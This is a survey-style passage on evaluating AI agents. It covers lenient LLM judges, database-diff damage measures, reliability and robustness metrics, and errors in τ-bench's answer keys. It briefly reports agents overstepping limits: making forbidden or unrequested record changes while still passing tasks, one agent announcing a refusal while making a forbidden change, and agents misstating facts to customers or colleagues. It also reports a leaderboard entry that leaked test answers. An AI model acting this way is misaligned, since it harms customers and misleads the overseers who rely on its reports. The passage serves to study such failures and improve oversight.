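Recent models can still be too lenient. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 reviewed 30 runs from ClawsBench, a benchmark of office tasks in simulated workspaces. Humans had found violations in five of the runs, and the committee flagged only one of those five. It agreed with the humans on 24 of the 30 runs, while a judge that passed every run would have agreed on 25. When violations are rare, testers therefore need to report precision and recall, because a judge that finds no violations can still have high overall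 agreement.

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs at a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, and a judge that saw only the request and that reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults. It could only have been guessing, because it received the same text for the faulty runs as for the originals. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of those faults and none of 100 clean runs. The desk was simple and the faults were artificial, so other judges shouldn't be expected to do as well on real runs.

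Im found a related problem with a language model that checked write calls before they took effect. In two retail runs, the model repeatedly rejected valid changes because it had received a shortened version of the conversation. That version left out the order's status in one run and the customer's identity check in the other.

A judge's reliability also depends on the question it is asked. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read files it shouldn't have, but struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions over a long log.

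A judge may even notice a fault without the test recording it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) reviewed their company's ordering agent for coffee and food in *Catching One in Five*. The judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer, matched the brand's tone and personalized its replies. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the order confirmation, and 113 of those conversations lost marks for tone. None of the notes stopped a conversation from passing, because the developers had never connected the judge's scores to the pass-or-fail decision. The result of an earlier batch, in which automatic testing caught only two of nine recurring problems, therefore reflects the system around the judge as much as the judge itself.

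These results help explain why the GPT-5 judge in Procedure-Aware Evaluation had such high precision. The judge had each task's correct outcome, answered specific questions and had to point to the turn at fault. A company can't supply the correct outcome for live conversations, so it shouldn't expect the same precision there.

Policy compliance is hard to judge partly because people disagree about what a policy requires. Im and his colleague agreed on only 74% of runs, even after they discussed their criteria and judged compliance again. Calling every run compliant would have matched their final labels more often than any of the four scoring methods in the main comparison did. The annotators in *PROBE* agreed almost perfectly, perhaps because they judged one specific policy at a time. Estimates of corrupt success are probably most reliable for rules that specific.

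### Damage measured from the records

AgentRelBench, the benchmark Khurdi used for his tests of simulated corporate support, measures damage without a judge. When a run ends, a program compares a copy of the entire database with the starting records. Each task has a list of changes the agent may make, and any other change counts as damage. A run whose only mistakes are within permitted changes is an ordinary failure.

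The original benchmark's checks judge task completion separately from damage, so a run can complete the task and still do damage. In the main task, the agent should reopen a support incident but leave alone a planned change that the advisory board hasn't approved. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Agent | Runs that passed the original checks | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|
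| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32 of 32 | 4 of 32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 of 32 | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

All four of DeepSeek's damaging runs were therefore corrupt successes, as were at least ten of gpt-oss's. "Damage" here includes unrequested edits to a description or note as well as deleted records.

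Khurdi made 2,128 runs with nine models on 20 tasks. No model did damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 runs out of 16. A tester who runs each task once will therefore often see a clean run from an agent that sometimes does damage. To measure how often, Khurdi took every pair of a model and a task with at least one damaging run and calculated:

miss rate = average of (1 − d/n)

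Here d is the number of damaging runs and n is the number of runs for the pair. In the development pool, which contains the four models used during task design, 13 pairs had at least one damaging run. Their miss rate was 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't in that pool, but five of its 32 runs did damage, which gives a similar miss rate of 84%. At a miss rate of 84%, a tester would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

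The 80% figure is a rough estimate because each of the 13 pairs had just eight runs, and eight of the pairs had exactly one damaging run. In later batches of the main task, Llama 3.3 70B went from 3 damaging runs out of 8 to 12 out of 16, while Qwen3 32B went from 3 out of 8 to 1 out of 16. Chance probably explains part of these changes, and differences between the companies hosting the models may explain some of the rest.

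Khurdi also tested three models that he hadn't used during development. Their miss rate was 57.5%, but only five pairs had any damage, and he had decided in advance that the test needed at least eight. His plan was also unclear about how to weight the pairs. Giving more weight to pairs with more damaging runs lowers the rate to 49.4%, just below the 50% threshold he had set for confirming the result.

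Khurdi designed most of the 20 tasks to make damage happen on some runs but not others, and all of them use one simulated company, so the results can't show how often agents do damage in ordinary work. Other tasks might lead an agent to do damage on every run. This happened in none of the new models' five damaging pairs, but the data are still compatible with it happening in up to 45% of damaging pairs.

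Stronger models did damage on fewer tasks. Llama 3.1 8B did damage on seven of the 20 tasks, and the four most capable models did so on one each. The models also differ in their training and number of runs, so capability may not be the only cause. The remaining damage is no easier for an auditor to find, because Opus 4.6 completed the one task where it did damage without harm in most runs.

### False statements and unreported changes

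Comparing databases can't reveal a false statement that leaves the records unchanged. In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, a customer named Mei Brown complained about a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5's agent looked up her account, which showed a regular membership, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The task required the agent to leave the records alone, and it did, so it got full marks. At a real airline, the colleague might have trusted the summary and paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

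Reading only the agent's messages misses the opposite fault, as when the Llama agent announced a refusal while making a forbidden change. Khurdi didn't test any judges on those runs. A full transcript includes tool calls, so a careful reader could notice the contradiction, and the execution consistency check is meant to catch it. But the judges in Im's test could also see the tool calls, and most of them still passed nearly all the forbidden changes.

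Testers can catch more of these faults by checking the records for changes and comparing them with what the agent told the customer. For rules about confirmation, they also need the order of events, because the customer must agree before the agent issues the refund.

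## Small changes that turn success into failure

The repeated-run tests used the same task in every run. Testers can also rerun a task with a harmless change, such as a reworded request, or a real obstacle, such as a tool that times out.

### A reliability study of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested both kinds of change on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. The first was τ-bench's airline domain without the 24 tasks in which Cuadron, Yu and colleagues had found errors (*SABER*, 2025), which left 26. The second was GAIA, a set of 165 questions with short answers that an agent finds by browsing the web, reading files or running code.

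| Condition | What the testers did |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Ran each task five times, at temperature 0 if the model had that setting |
| Paraphrases | Had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task |
| Tool faults | Gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout |
| New formats | Renamed fields and parameters, and changed how tools wrote dates and times |

After each run, Rabanser and colleagues also asked the agent how confident it was in its result and had GPT-4o check the run for rule violations. They used these data to compute 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall reliability score averages the first three categories. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

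### Consistent results and consistent paths

Outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. If an agent succeeds in all five runs of one task, four of another and three of a third, the tasks score 1, 0.36 and 0.04, and the average is 0.47. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, explains that an earlier formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so scores from the first version of the paper are too low.

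Luck can make the score too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it would average 0.2, because its results sometimes agree by chance.

Two other measures compare the agent's actions across runs. Suppose an agent handles the kettle refund twice. The first time, it looks up the customer, then the order, and issues the refund. The second time, it looks up the order first, then the customer.

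- **Distributional trajectory consistency** compares how often the agent used each type of action. For each pair of runs, the testers calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes of actions and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. They average it and subtract the result from 1. The two refund runs have the same mix, so they score 1.
- **Sequential trajectory consistency** compares the order of the actions. The testers count the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one sequence into the other, and divide by the length of the longer sequence. They then average over pairs and subtract from 1. Turning one refund run into the other takes two replacements in a sequence of three, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

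Agents scored higher on the mix of actions than on their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and see it as a limitation in how agents plan. That conclusion seems too strong, because the order score, as defined, can never exceed the mix score. Any difference in the mix also makes the sequences differ.

### Why reliability appeared to rise slowly

Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can do a task in more ways.

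The table shows three agents' airline results, from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Each of the last three measures before the overall score is the agent's success rate under a changed condition divided by its normal success rate, with a maximum of 1.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | GPT-5.2 (2025) | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
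|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Consistency in mix of actions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Consistency in order of actions | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Tolerance of tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tolerance of new formats | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Tolerance of paraphrases | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

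GPT-5.5 succeeded almost four times as often as Claude 3 Haiku, but its outcome consistency was only 0.07 higher, because the measure counts consistent failure the same as consistent success. The success rates and consistency scores fit three runs of each task, not the five that the paper describes. If there were three, Haiku got the same result every time on 19 of the 26 tasks, including at least 16 that it always failed. GPT-5.5 did so on 21, including at least 18 that it always solved.

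Rabanser and colleagues' measure of reliability is independent of ability, as they intended, so the slow rise in overall reliability doesn't mean that customers can depend on new agents only slightly more than on old ones. Temperature settings may also have hidden some progress. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so these ran at their defaults, while the older models without reasoning ran at 0.

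Recent models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not always better at recognizing which runs had failed. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 had a 72% chance of giving a successful run a higher confidence rating than a failed one, compared with 57% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for guessing. On GAIA, though, some of the newest models were worse at this than their predecessors.

### Whether capable agents need a separate reliability score

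Until agents are nearly perfect, their success rates alone won't show how consistent they are. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable, so reliability doesn't need to be measured separately. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that developers keep writing harder benchmarks.

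The objection is stronger for benchmarks that agents have almost solved. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, succeeds on 99.3% of τ²-bench's telecom tasks, so its outcome consistency can't be below 0.97. But success on the original tasks doesn't show how an agent would handle a new date format or an angry customer, so there is still reason to test robustness separately.

Another objection is that variety can be good. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would not be very useful, and an agent in training has to try different approaches to find better ones. Rabanser and colleagues let users drop or reweight measures, which solves this for a company choosing an agent for its own use. But the published overall score includes path consistency, so an agent that takes different valid routes scores lower unless the reader recalculates the score.

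### Reworded requests and reformatted results

The paraphrases imitate how people type. One GAIA question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its rewordings begins "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" Across both benchmarks, the 15 agents kept 76% to 96% of their normal success rate when the testers reworded the tasks. Most recent models lost little on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA.

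Rabanser and colleagues think the airline tools limit the harm from rewording instructions, because an agent can act on a booking request in only a few ways. By contrast, an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may search for the wrong thing and build on the mistake. The simulated user may also limit the harm. On τ-bench, the reworded instruction goes to the model playing the customer, which writes its own messages, so the agent never sees the new wording directly.

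Some of the drop may also come from faulty paraphrases. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve the meaning, but the only filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe removed rewordings of fewer than ten characters. An agent that gave a different answer because the paraphrase had changed the question's meaning would look brittle in this test.

In the format test, a field called `flight_number` might become `flightNumber`, and a departure at "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM". Most agents handled these changes well. GPT-5.5 lost about 8% of its successes on the airline tasks, but with only 26 tasks, that could be chance.

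### Tools that fail with and without an error

Tool faults barely lowered most agents' success rates, but the test was easier than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the study's published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The three retries have 30%, 50% and 70% chances of working, so all of them fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and the agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), 5% to 10% of calls fail at the lightest level and 25% to 30% at the heaviest.

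Faults are harder to handle when the tool doesn't report them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) gave six models 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard and inserted at most one fault per run. A timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter produced an error message. In the fourth kind of fault, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

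| Fault | Share of runs in which the agent reported or reacted to a problem |
|---|---|
| Error message | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| No fault | 26.8% |

The last figure isn't zero partly because the simulated tools sometimes return genuine errors. Agents also can't be expected to notice every wrong value. If a tool reports that the kettle cost £40 instead of £30, the agent may have nothing to compare it with. But telling agents to check each result didn't help them notice more problems, and models with extended reasoning noticed them less often than their counterparts without it.

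Kraishan also checked whether each run with a fault ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, so without that baseline, a tester would have blamed the faults for much of the agents' ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate below the baseline, to 39.9%, even though the tool worked again on the next call.

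### Wrong or irrelevant information

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and corporate law) and Toolathlon (everyday software). In each altered version of a task, they changed one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier in the conversation, or the tool descriptions. They changed each in three ways, by removing information the agent needed, adding something irrelevant, or replacing something true with something false, which made 12 altered versions of each task. If information was missing, the agent could still succeed by asking a simulated user for it.

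| Agent | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

All ten models lost points on both benchmarks. The two DeepSeek models had similar scores on the original APEX tasks, but Flash lost 41 points and Pro lost fewer than four. Each agent ran each version only once, so small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

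Only the irrelevant additions fit the definition of a harmless change, because an agent that has to ask for missing information or detect a false instruction is doing a harder task. On APEX-Agents, irrelevant additions still hurt performance more on average than either of the other two types, at least for the five models with detailed results. That is good evidence of brittleness, because the added text didn't change what the agent had to do. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request hurt performance far more than the other changes did.

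False tool descriptions lowered the success rate of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, by 21 points, though this figure comes from only 19 cases. Adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered the rate by about five points. In one case, a tool was falsely described as able to read only certain types of file. Calling a missing tool produces an error, but a tool with a false description still works, so the agent gets no warning.

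Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the agent expressed no doubt about any value or conclusion, and it never mentioned the possibility in any of the 30 that someone had changed its instructions, context or tools. Some of these runs might have failed even without the change, since the agent had solved each original task only once.

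### Customers who are hard to serve

The simulated customers in most benchmarks are patient and stay on topic. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built four kinds of difficult customer based on marketing research and logs of real chatbot conversations. They tested five models on 157 τ-bench tasks and on 89 MultiWOZ booking tasks, which they rebuilt with a modifiable database. The table shows the drop in success rate relative to each model's rate with a cooperative customer, averaged over the five models.

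| Customer's behavior | Example | GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on τ-bench | Average drop, τ-bench | Average drop, MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | | 45.5% | | |
| Asks for unavailable services | Wants a window seat when the tool can't choose seats | 41.7% | 11% | 13% |
| Goes off topic | Asks for travel tips, and complains if the agent ignores the question | 39.5% | 28% | 31% |
| Is impatient | Becomes angry after a delay or failure, and stays angry | 45.1% | 13% | 8% |
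| Sends incomplete messages | "Book train, 2" | 45.4% | 11% | 24% |

These customers still provided all the necessary information. A language model tracked which facts the customer had given and kept the conversation going until none were missing. If a later check found one missing, the testers reran the conversation. The drops therefore come mainly from the customers' manner and extra requests, not from agents lacking the facts.

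Customers who went off topic caused the largest drop. On τ-bench, agents more often left out a required tool call when they also had to make conversation. Agents had at most 30 steps per task. GPT-4.1-nano drew the most complaints for ignoring the customer's remarks and often ran out of steps. A company that allowed longer conversations might see a smaller drop. Impatient customers made all the agents apologize more, which also used up steps.

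Customer behaviors that did little harm separately could do more harm together. GPT-4.1-mini's τ-bench success rate hardly changed when customers were impatient or when they sent incomplete messages, but it fell from 45.5% to 38.1% when impatient customers sent incomplete messages.

Part of this brittleness may come from training. Shim and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on successful MultiWOZ conversations with cooperative customers. The model succeeded 91.6% of the time with cooperative customers but only 61.2% with customers who asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult customers to the training data raised the 61.2% to 85.7% without lowering success with cooperative customers.

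The evidence that these customers are realistic is limited. Nine annotators preferred them about 70% of the time to customers that a model played from a prompt alone, but didn't compare either kind with real people. The agents were small or are now old, so current agents might lose much less. But the terse messages resemble those that human participants sent in the τ-bench experiments, so at least that behavior is common in practice.

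### One write too many or too few

A run can also fail without any outside change if the agent makes one wrong write call, even when it does everything else correctly. Cuadron and colleagues compared the effects of deviations in write calls and read calls on τ-bench. For each task, they counted the write calls and read calls in a successful run and measured how far the counts in other runs differed from these. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each additional deviation of either kind changed the odds of success.

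| Domain | Agent | Odds of success multiplied by, per write call of difference | Per read call of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Airline | Qwen3-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Retail | GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Retail | Qwen3-Thinking | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Retail | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

For example, if GPT-5 has an 80% chance of success in the airline domain, its odds are 4 to 1. One extra or missing write call would multiply those odds by 0.13, lowering the chance to 34%. One extra or missing read call would lower it only to 79%.

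Cuadron and colleagues conclude that mistakes in write calls are the main cause of failure. But much of this result follows from τ-bench's end-state scoring, because an extra or missing write usually changes the final records, while a read never does. The regression also counts calls without checking their content. If an agent refunds the wrong item but makes the right number of writes, the regression records no deviation even though the run fails.

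The result is more useful for deciding where to check an agent's work than for finding where its mistakes begin. Only 14% to 18% of the steps were write calls, so a company could have a person confirm each one without reviewing most of the run. But if an agent doesn't look up the delivery date and then issues a refund that the policy forbids, the analysis counts an extra write, even though the agent's first mistake was the missing read.

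## Whether the failures belong to the agent or to the benchmark

An agent that completes a task in three runs out of eight looks brittle. But that conclusion follows from the score only if several things are true of the test:

- The answer key is right.
- The key covers every acceptable outcome.
- The scorer passes runs in which the agent did the job and fails the others.
- Neither the tasks nor the testing software gives away the answers.

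The simulated user must also follow its instructions, which, as the earlier comparisons showed, it doesn't always do.

These faults give different false impressions. Suppose the answer key for the leaking kettle wrongly lists a refund of £40. An agent that refunds the correct £30 every time fails every run, so it looks incapable. Now suppose the key is right, but the customer has bought two kettles and her instructions don't say which one leaks. The model playing her picks one at random, so the same agent passes some runs and fails others, and it looks brittle. Lenient scoring and leaked answers make an agent look better than it is.

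### Errors in τ-bench's answer keys

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench by hand. In one retail task, the answer key required exchanging an item for an identical one, although the shop's policy requires a different option. In one airline task, a customer with a delayed flight didn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate. An agent that followed the policy therefore scored zero.

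Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. An agent that scored well above 70% on the uncorrected airline tasks would have to repeat some of the answer key's mistakes, which would suggest that it had seen the answers.

They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary details. In one, the simulated customer was supposed to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the key accepted only one. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys, added the missing details and released the result as τ-bench Verified. The table shows average success rates over three runs.

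| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 had the lowest airline score of the three on the original tasks and the highest on the corrected ones. Its failure rate there fell from 55% to 21%. Wrong answer keys don't account for the whole drop, since the more detailed instructions probably also made some tasks easier.

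A faulty benchmark can also mislead developers about which remedies work. Cuadron and colleagues tested a safeguard that reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm before each write call. It raised GPT-5's airline score by 17.3 points on the original tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones. Claude's retail score rose by 5.0 points on the original tasks and fell by 1.3 on the corrected ones. Only Qwen3 gained more on the corrected tasks in both domains, although the paper describes the gains as consistently larger on those tasks.

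The number of faulty tasks depends on what counts as a fault. Based on the same review, Rabanser and colleagues report 24 faulty tasks out of 50 in the airline set, including tasks with wrong passenger details in the answer key, cancellations that the policy forbids, ambiguous descriptions, and flights whose dates have already passed. Keren and colleagues counted only 8 of the 50 as invalid, because they included a task only if its correction changed an action or substantially rewrote the instructions. A ceiling of 70% implies about 15 tasks that no agent could pass by following the rules. It is therefore too strong to say that half the tasks are wrong, but even 8 invalid tasks would be enough to change the order of agents with similar scores.

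### What changes without the faulty tasks

Rabanser and colleagues compared their reliability measures on all 50 airline tasks and on the 26 sound ones. The table averages results for the 13 agents on Princeton's pages *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* and *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and 1 is the best score. The consistency figures appear to predate Princeton's correction of the consistency formula, so they give the share of tasks on which every run had the same result.

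| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 checked tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Safety | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Tasks with the same result on every run | 52% | 52% |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The success rate rose because the agents passed the 24 removed tasks only about a quarter of the time. Calibration also improved because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

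After the 24 tasks were removed, consistency and robustness went up for some agents and down for others, and the averages barely changed. Outcome consistency counts consistent failure the same as consistent success, so an answer key that no run can match gives an agent a perfect score of 1, even on a task it handles correctly in only three runs out of five. Wrong keys can hide inconsistency in this way, while ambiguous instructions can make an agent look less consistent than it is. The two effects may have roughly canceled out over the removed tasks, which would help explain why the averages changed so little.

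Robustness is a ratio of success rates, so impossible tasks don't affect it. An agent that passes 20 of 50 tasks normally and 18 of 50 after rewording scores 0.9. If testers remove 20 impossible tasks, the agent passes 20 of 30 and 18 of 30, and still scores 0.9.

Errors in the benchmark therefore explain a large part of the low airline success rates, but they can't be the main reason agents get different results on different runs, because the agents were just as inconsistent on the checked tasks. The simulated customer may still cause some of the remaining inconsistency, and 26 tasks are too few to detect a small change.

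pass^k doesn't have this protection. An impossible task contributes zero to it, so on a benchmark where 30% of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of 70%. A low pass^k on uncorrected tasks combines the agent's inconsistency with the benchmark's errors. Comparing pass^k with the average success rate on the same tasks separates them better, because impossible tasks lower both by the same proportion.

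### Acceptable outcomes that the key leaves out

Even when an answer key correctly describes one good outcome, the benchmark can fail an agent that finds another. The airline's rules forbid changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but they allow a passenger to upgrade the cabin and then change the flights. An agent that knows only the first rule will refuse the request, though it could help by upgrading the ticket first. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 found a permitted solution that an airline task scored as a failure.

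An agent that takes such a route within the written policy has followed its instructions, even if an airline might see the route as a loophole and want to close it. The failure therefore doesn't show whether the agent is brittle. If the agent finds the route on some runs and refuses on others, the scorer will record inconsistent results even though both responses follow the rules.

When Cao and colleagues read airline runs for their study of corrupt success, they found a few tasks with this fault. In some of them, two scoring criteria contradicted each other. The written statement of what the agent should do allowed the alternative route, but the database comparison failed any run that changed the records.

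### How often scorers and people disagree

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, measured scoring errors across four benchmarks. They ran one agent on each benchmark and had three experts review 496 runs, including the tool calls, results, state changes and final replies. The experts judged whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted and resolved disagreements by discussion. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task. Two of the benchmarks have MCP in their names, which stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools.

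| Benchmark | How it scores runs | Tasks | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database comparison and checks on messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| Berkeley leaderboard, version 4 | Form of the calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| All | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

In τ²-bench's retail domain, the scorer failed eight good runs and passed three bad ones. Correcting all 11 verdicts would raise the agent's score by about 4.5 points. A flawless agent marked as failing the same eight tasks would score 93%, close to the 92% ceiling that Cuadron and colleagues estimated.

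In one of the good runs that failed, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of her other upcoming flights. The agent made all five expected calls, left the records in the right state and gave the total as $708, the sum of $402 and $306. The scorer looked for "1628" in its reply, a total that included the reservations she was canceling. (Vaghasiya and colleagues list this as a retail task, but it clearly belongs to the airline domain.)

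Their example of a bad run that passed is less convincing. The customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed because the records were unchanged, which matched the answer key. The experts judged whether she got what she wanted, but the policy sometimes requires an agent to refuse a request or transfer it to a human. If the policy required that here, the pass was correct.

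The 18.5% is therefore a rate of disagreement, not of scoring errors. People can be wrong too, and in Im's study of τ²-bench runs, two reviewers agreed on policy compliance only 74% of the time. Each benchmark's rate also depends on which agent Vaghasiya and colleagues ran, because a strict scorer is more likely to misjudge an agent that approaches tasks in unusual ways.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran the same agent on all of LiveMCPBench 23 times. Its scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a spread of 18 tasks out of 95. On each run, a language model writes new grading criteria for every task, and a second call to the model judges the agent against them. The criteria, the verdicts and the agent's behavior can all change between runs, so the spread doesn't show how inconsistent the agent was. Grading one saved set of runs 23 times would have shown how much of the variation came from the judge.

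To reduce such errors, Vaghasiya and colleagues built their own benchmark, which checks the final state with code and uses an LLM judge only for what code can't check, such as the clarity of a reply. The benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of 420 runs and were too strict on the other 19. But its tasks differ from those in the four audited benchmarks, so agreement may be better partly because the runs were easier to score.

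### Passing without doing the job

When an agent should refuse a request, doing nothing can be enough to pass a τ-bench task. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that ends the conversation immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Because it behaves identically on every run, those figures are both its pass@k and its pass^k for any k.

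The do-nothing agent's 38% is higher than GPT-4o's score in the original 2024 airline tests. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard run by Princeton, 13 of the 26 entries score below it. Those entries still have some use, since an agent that does nothing never helps a customer who is entitled to a change. But because errors in the answer key limit scores to about 70%, even a perfect agent would beat the do-nothing agent by only about 32 points.

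Zhu and colleagues found a related weakness in tasks that require the agent to state a fact but not to change the records. If the required text is as short as "4", an agent can pass by giving a random answer or printing all the data it can find.

The simulated customer can also end a conversation before the agent acts on a mistake, so that a bad run is scored as a success. In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, Sophia Taylor wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket because of a family emergency. The policy didn't allow it, but the agent offered to cancel the ticket and send her a $100 certificate that she wasn't entitled to. She agreed, and the model playing her put the stop marker in the same message. The agent never got a turn to make the forbidden change, so the records stayed as they were and the run got full marks.

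In another case, Liam Khan wanted to move his outbound flight and upgrade three passengers to business class for less than $1,000 extra. The agent quoted him $1,197, the new fare for one passenger, as the total for all three, and put the extra cost at $474. He agreed and ended the conversation in the same message. The real total was $3,591, which put the extra cost well over his limit, and the answer key listed no changes. This run also passed, because the conversation ended before the agent could make the changes.

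A good run can also fail because the simulated customer ends it too early. If the answer key requires a write call and the customer ends the conversation immediately after agreeing to it, the agent can't make the call. An agent that behaves identically on two runs can then pass one and fail the other, which lowers its pass^k score just as brittleness would. Testers can detect this by searching for runs that end with the customer agreeing to a write that hasn't happened yet.

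### Leaked answers and differences in software

On December 8, 2025, Princeton removed one agent's results from its airline leaderboard. Before each task, the agent gave the model a file of worked examples that included tasks from the test itself. Such a leak can raise consistency as well as the success rate, because a model that copies a solution is likely to produce the same one every time. It could also hide brittleness that would show up when a customer asked for something new.

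τ-bench's tasks are public, so a model could also have seen them in training. That is harder to detect than a file of examples. Testers can check for it by writing new tasks of the same kind and seeing whether the score falls, although it may fall simply because the new tasks are harder.

The same leaderboard has two entries for OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting, with scores of 56% and 18%. Each comes from a single run, but chance is very unlikely to explain a 38-point gap over 50 tasks. The more likely cause is the software that connects the model to the tools. Someone who saw only the lower score could easily blame the model for a fault in that software.

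### Failures that remain

Correcting a benchmark doesn't remove most agents' failures. GPT-5 still failed about one in five of the corrected airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues had an LLM judge look for rule violations on the 26 checked tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model, though the newest models had far fewer violations overall.

Ray and colleagues also examined failed runs from their voice version of the benchmark and attributed 79% to 90% of the failures to the agent's behavior. Voice agents can also fail by mishearing names and email addresses, so this share may not apply to text agents. Still, it is evidence against blaming most failures on the simulated user or the scoring.

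### τ³-bench and current scores

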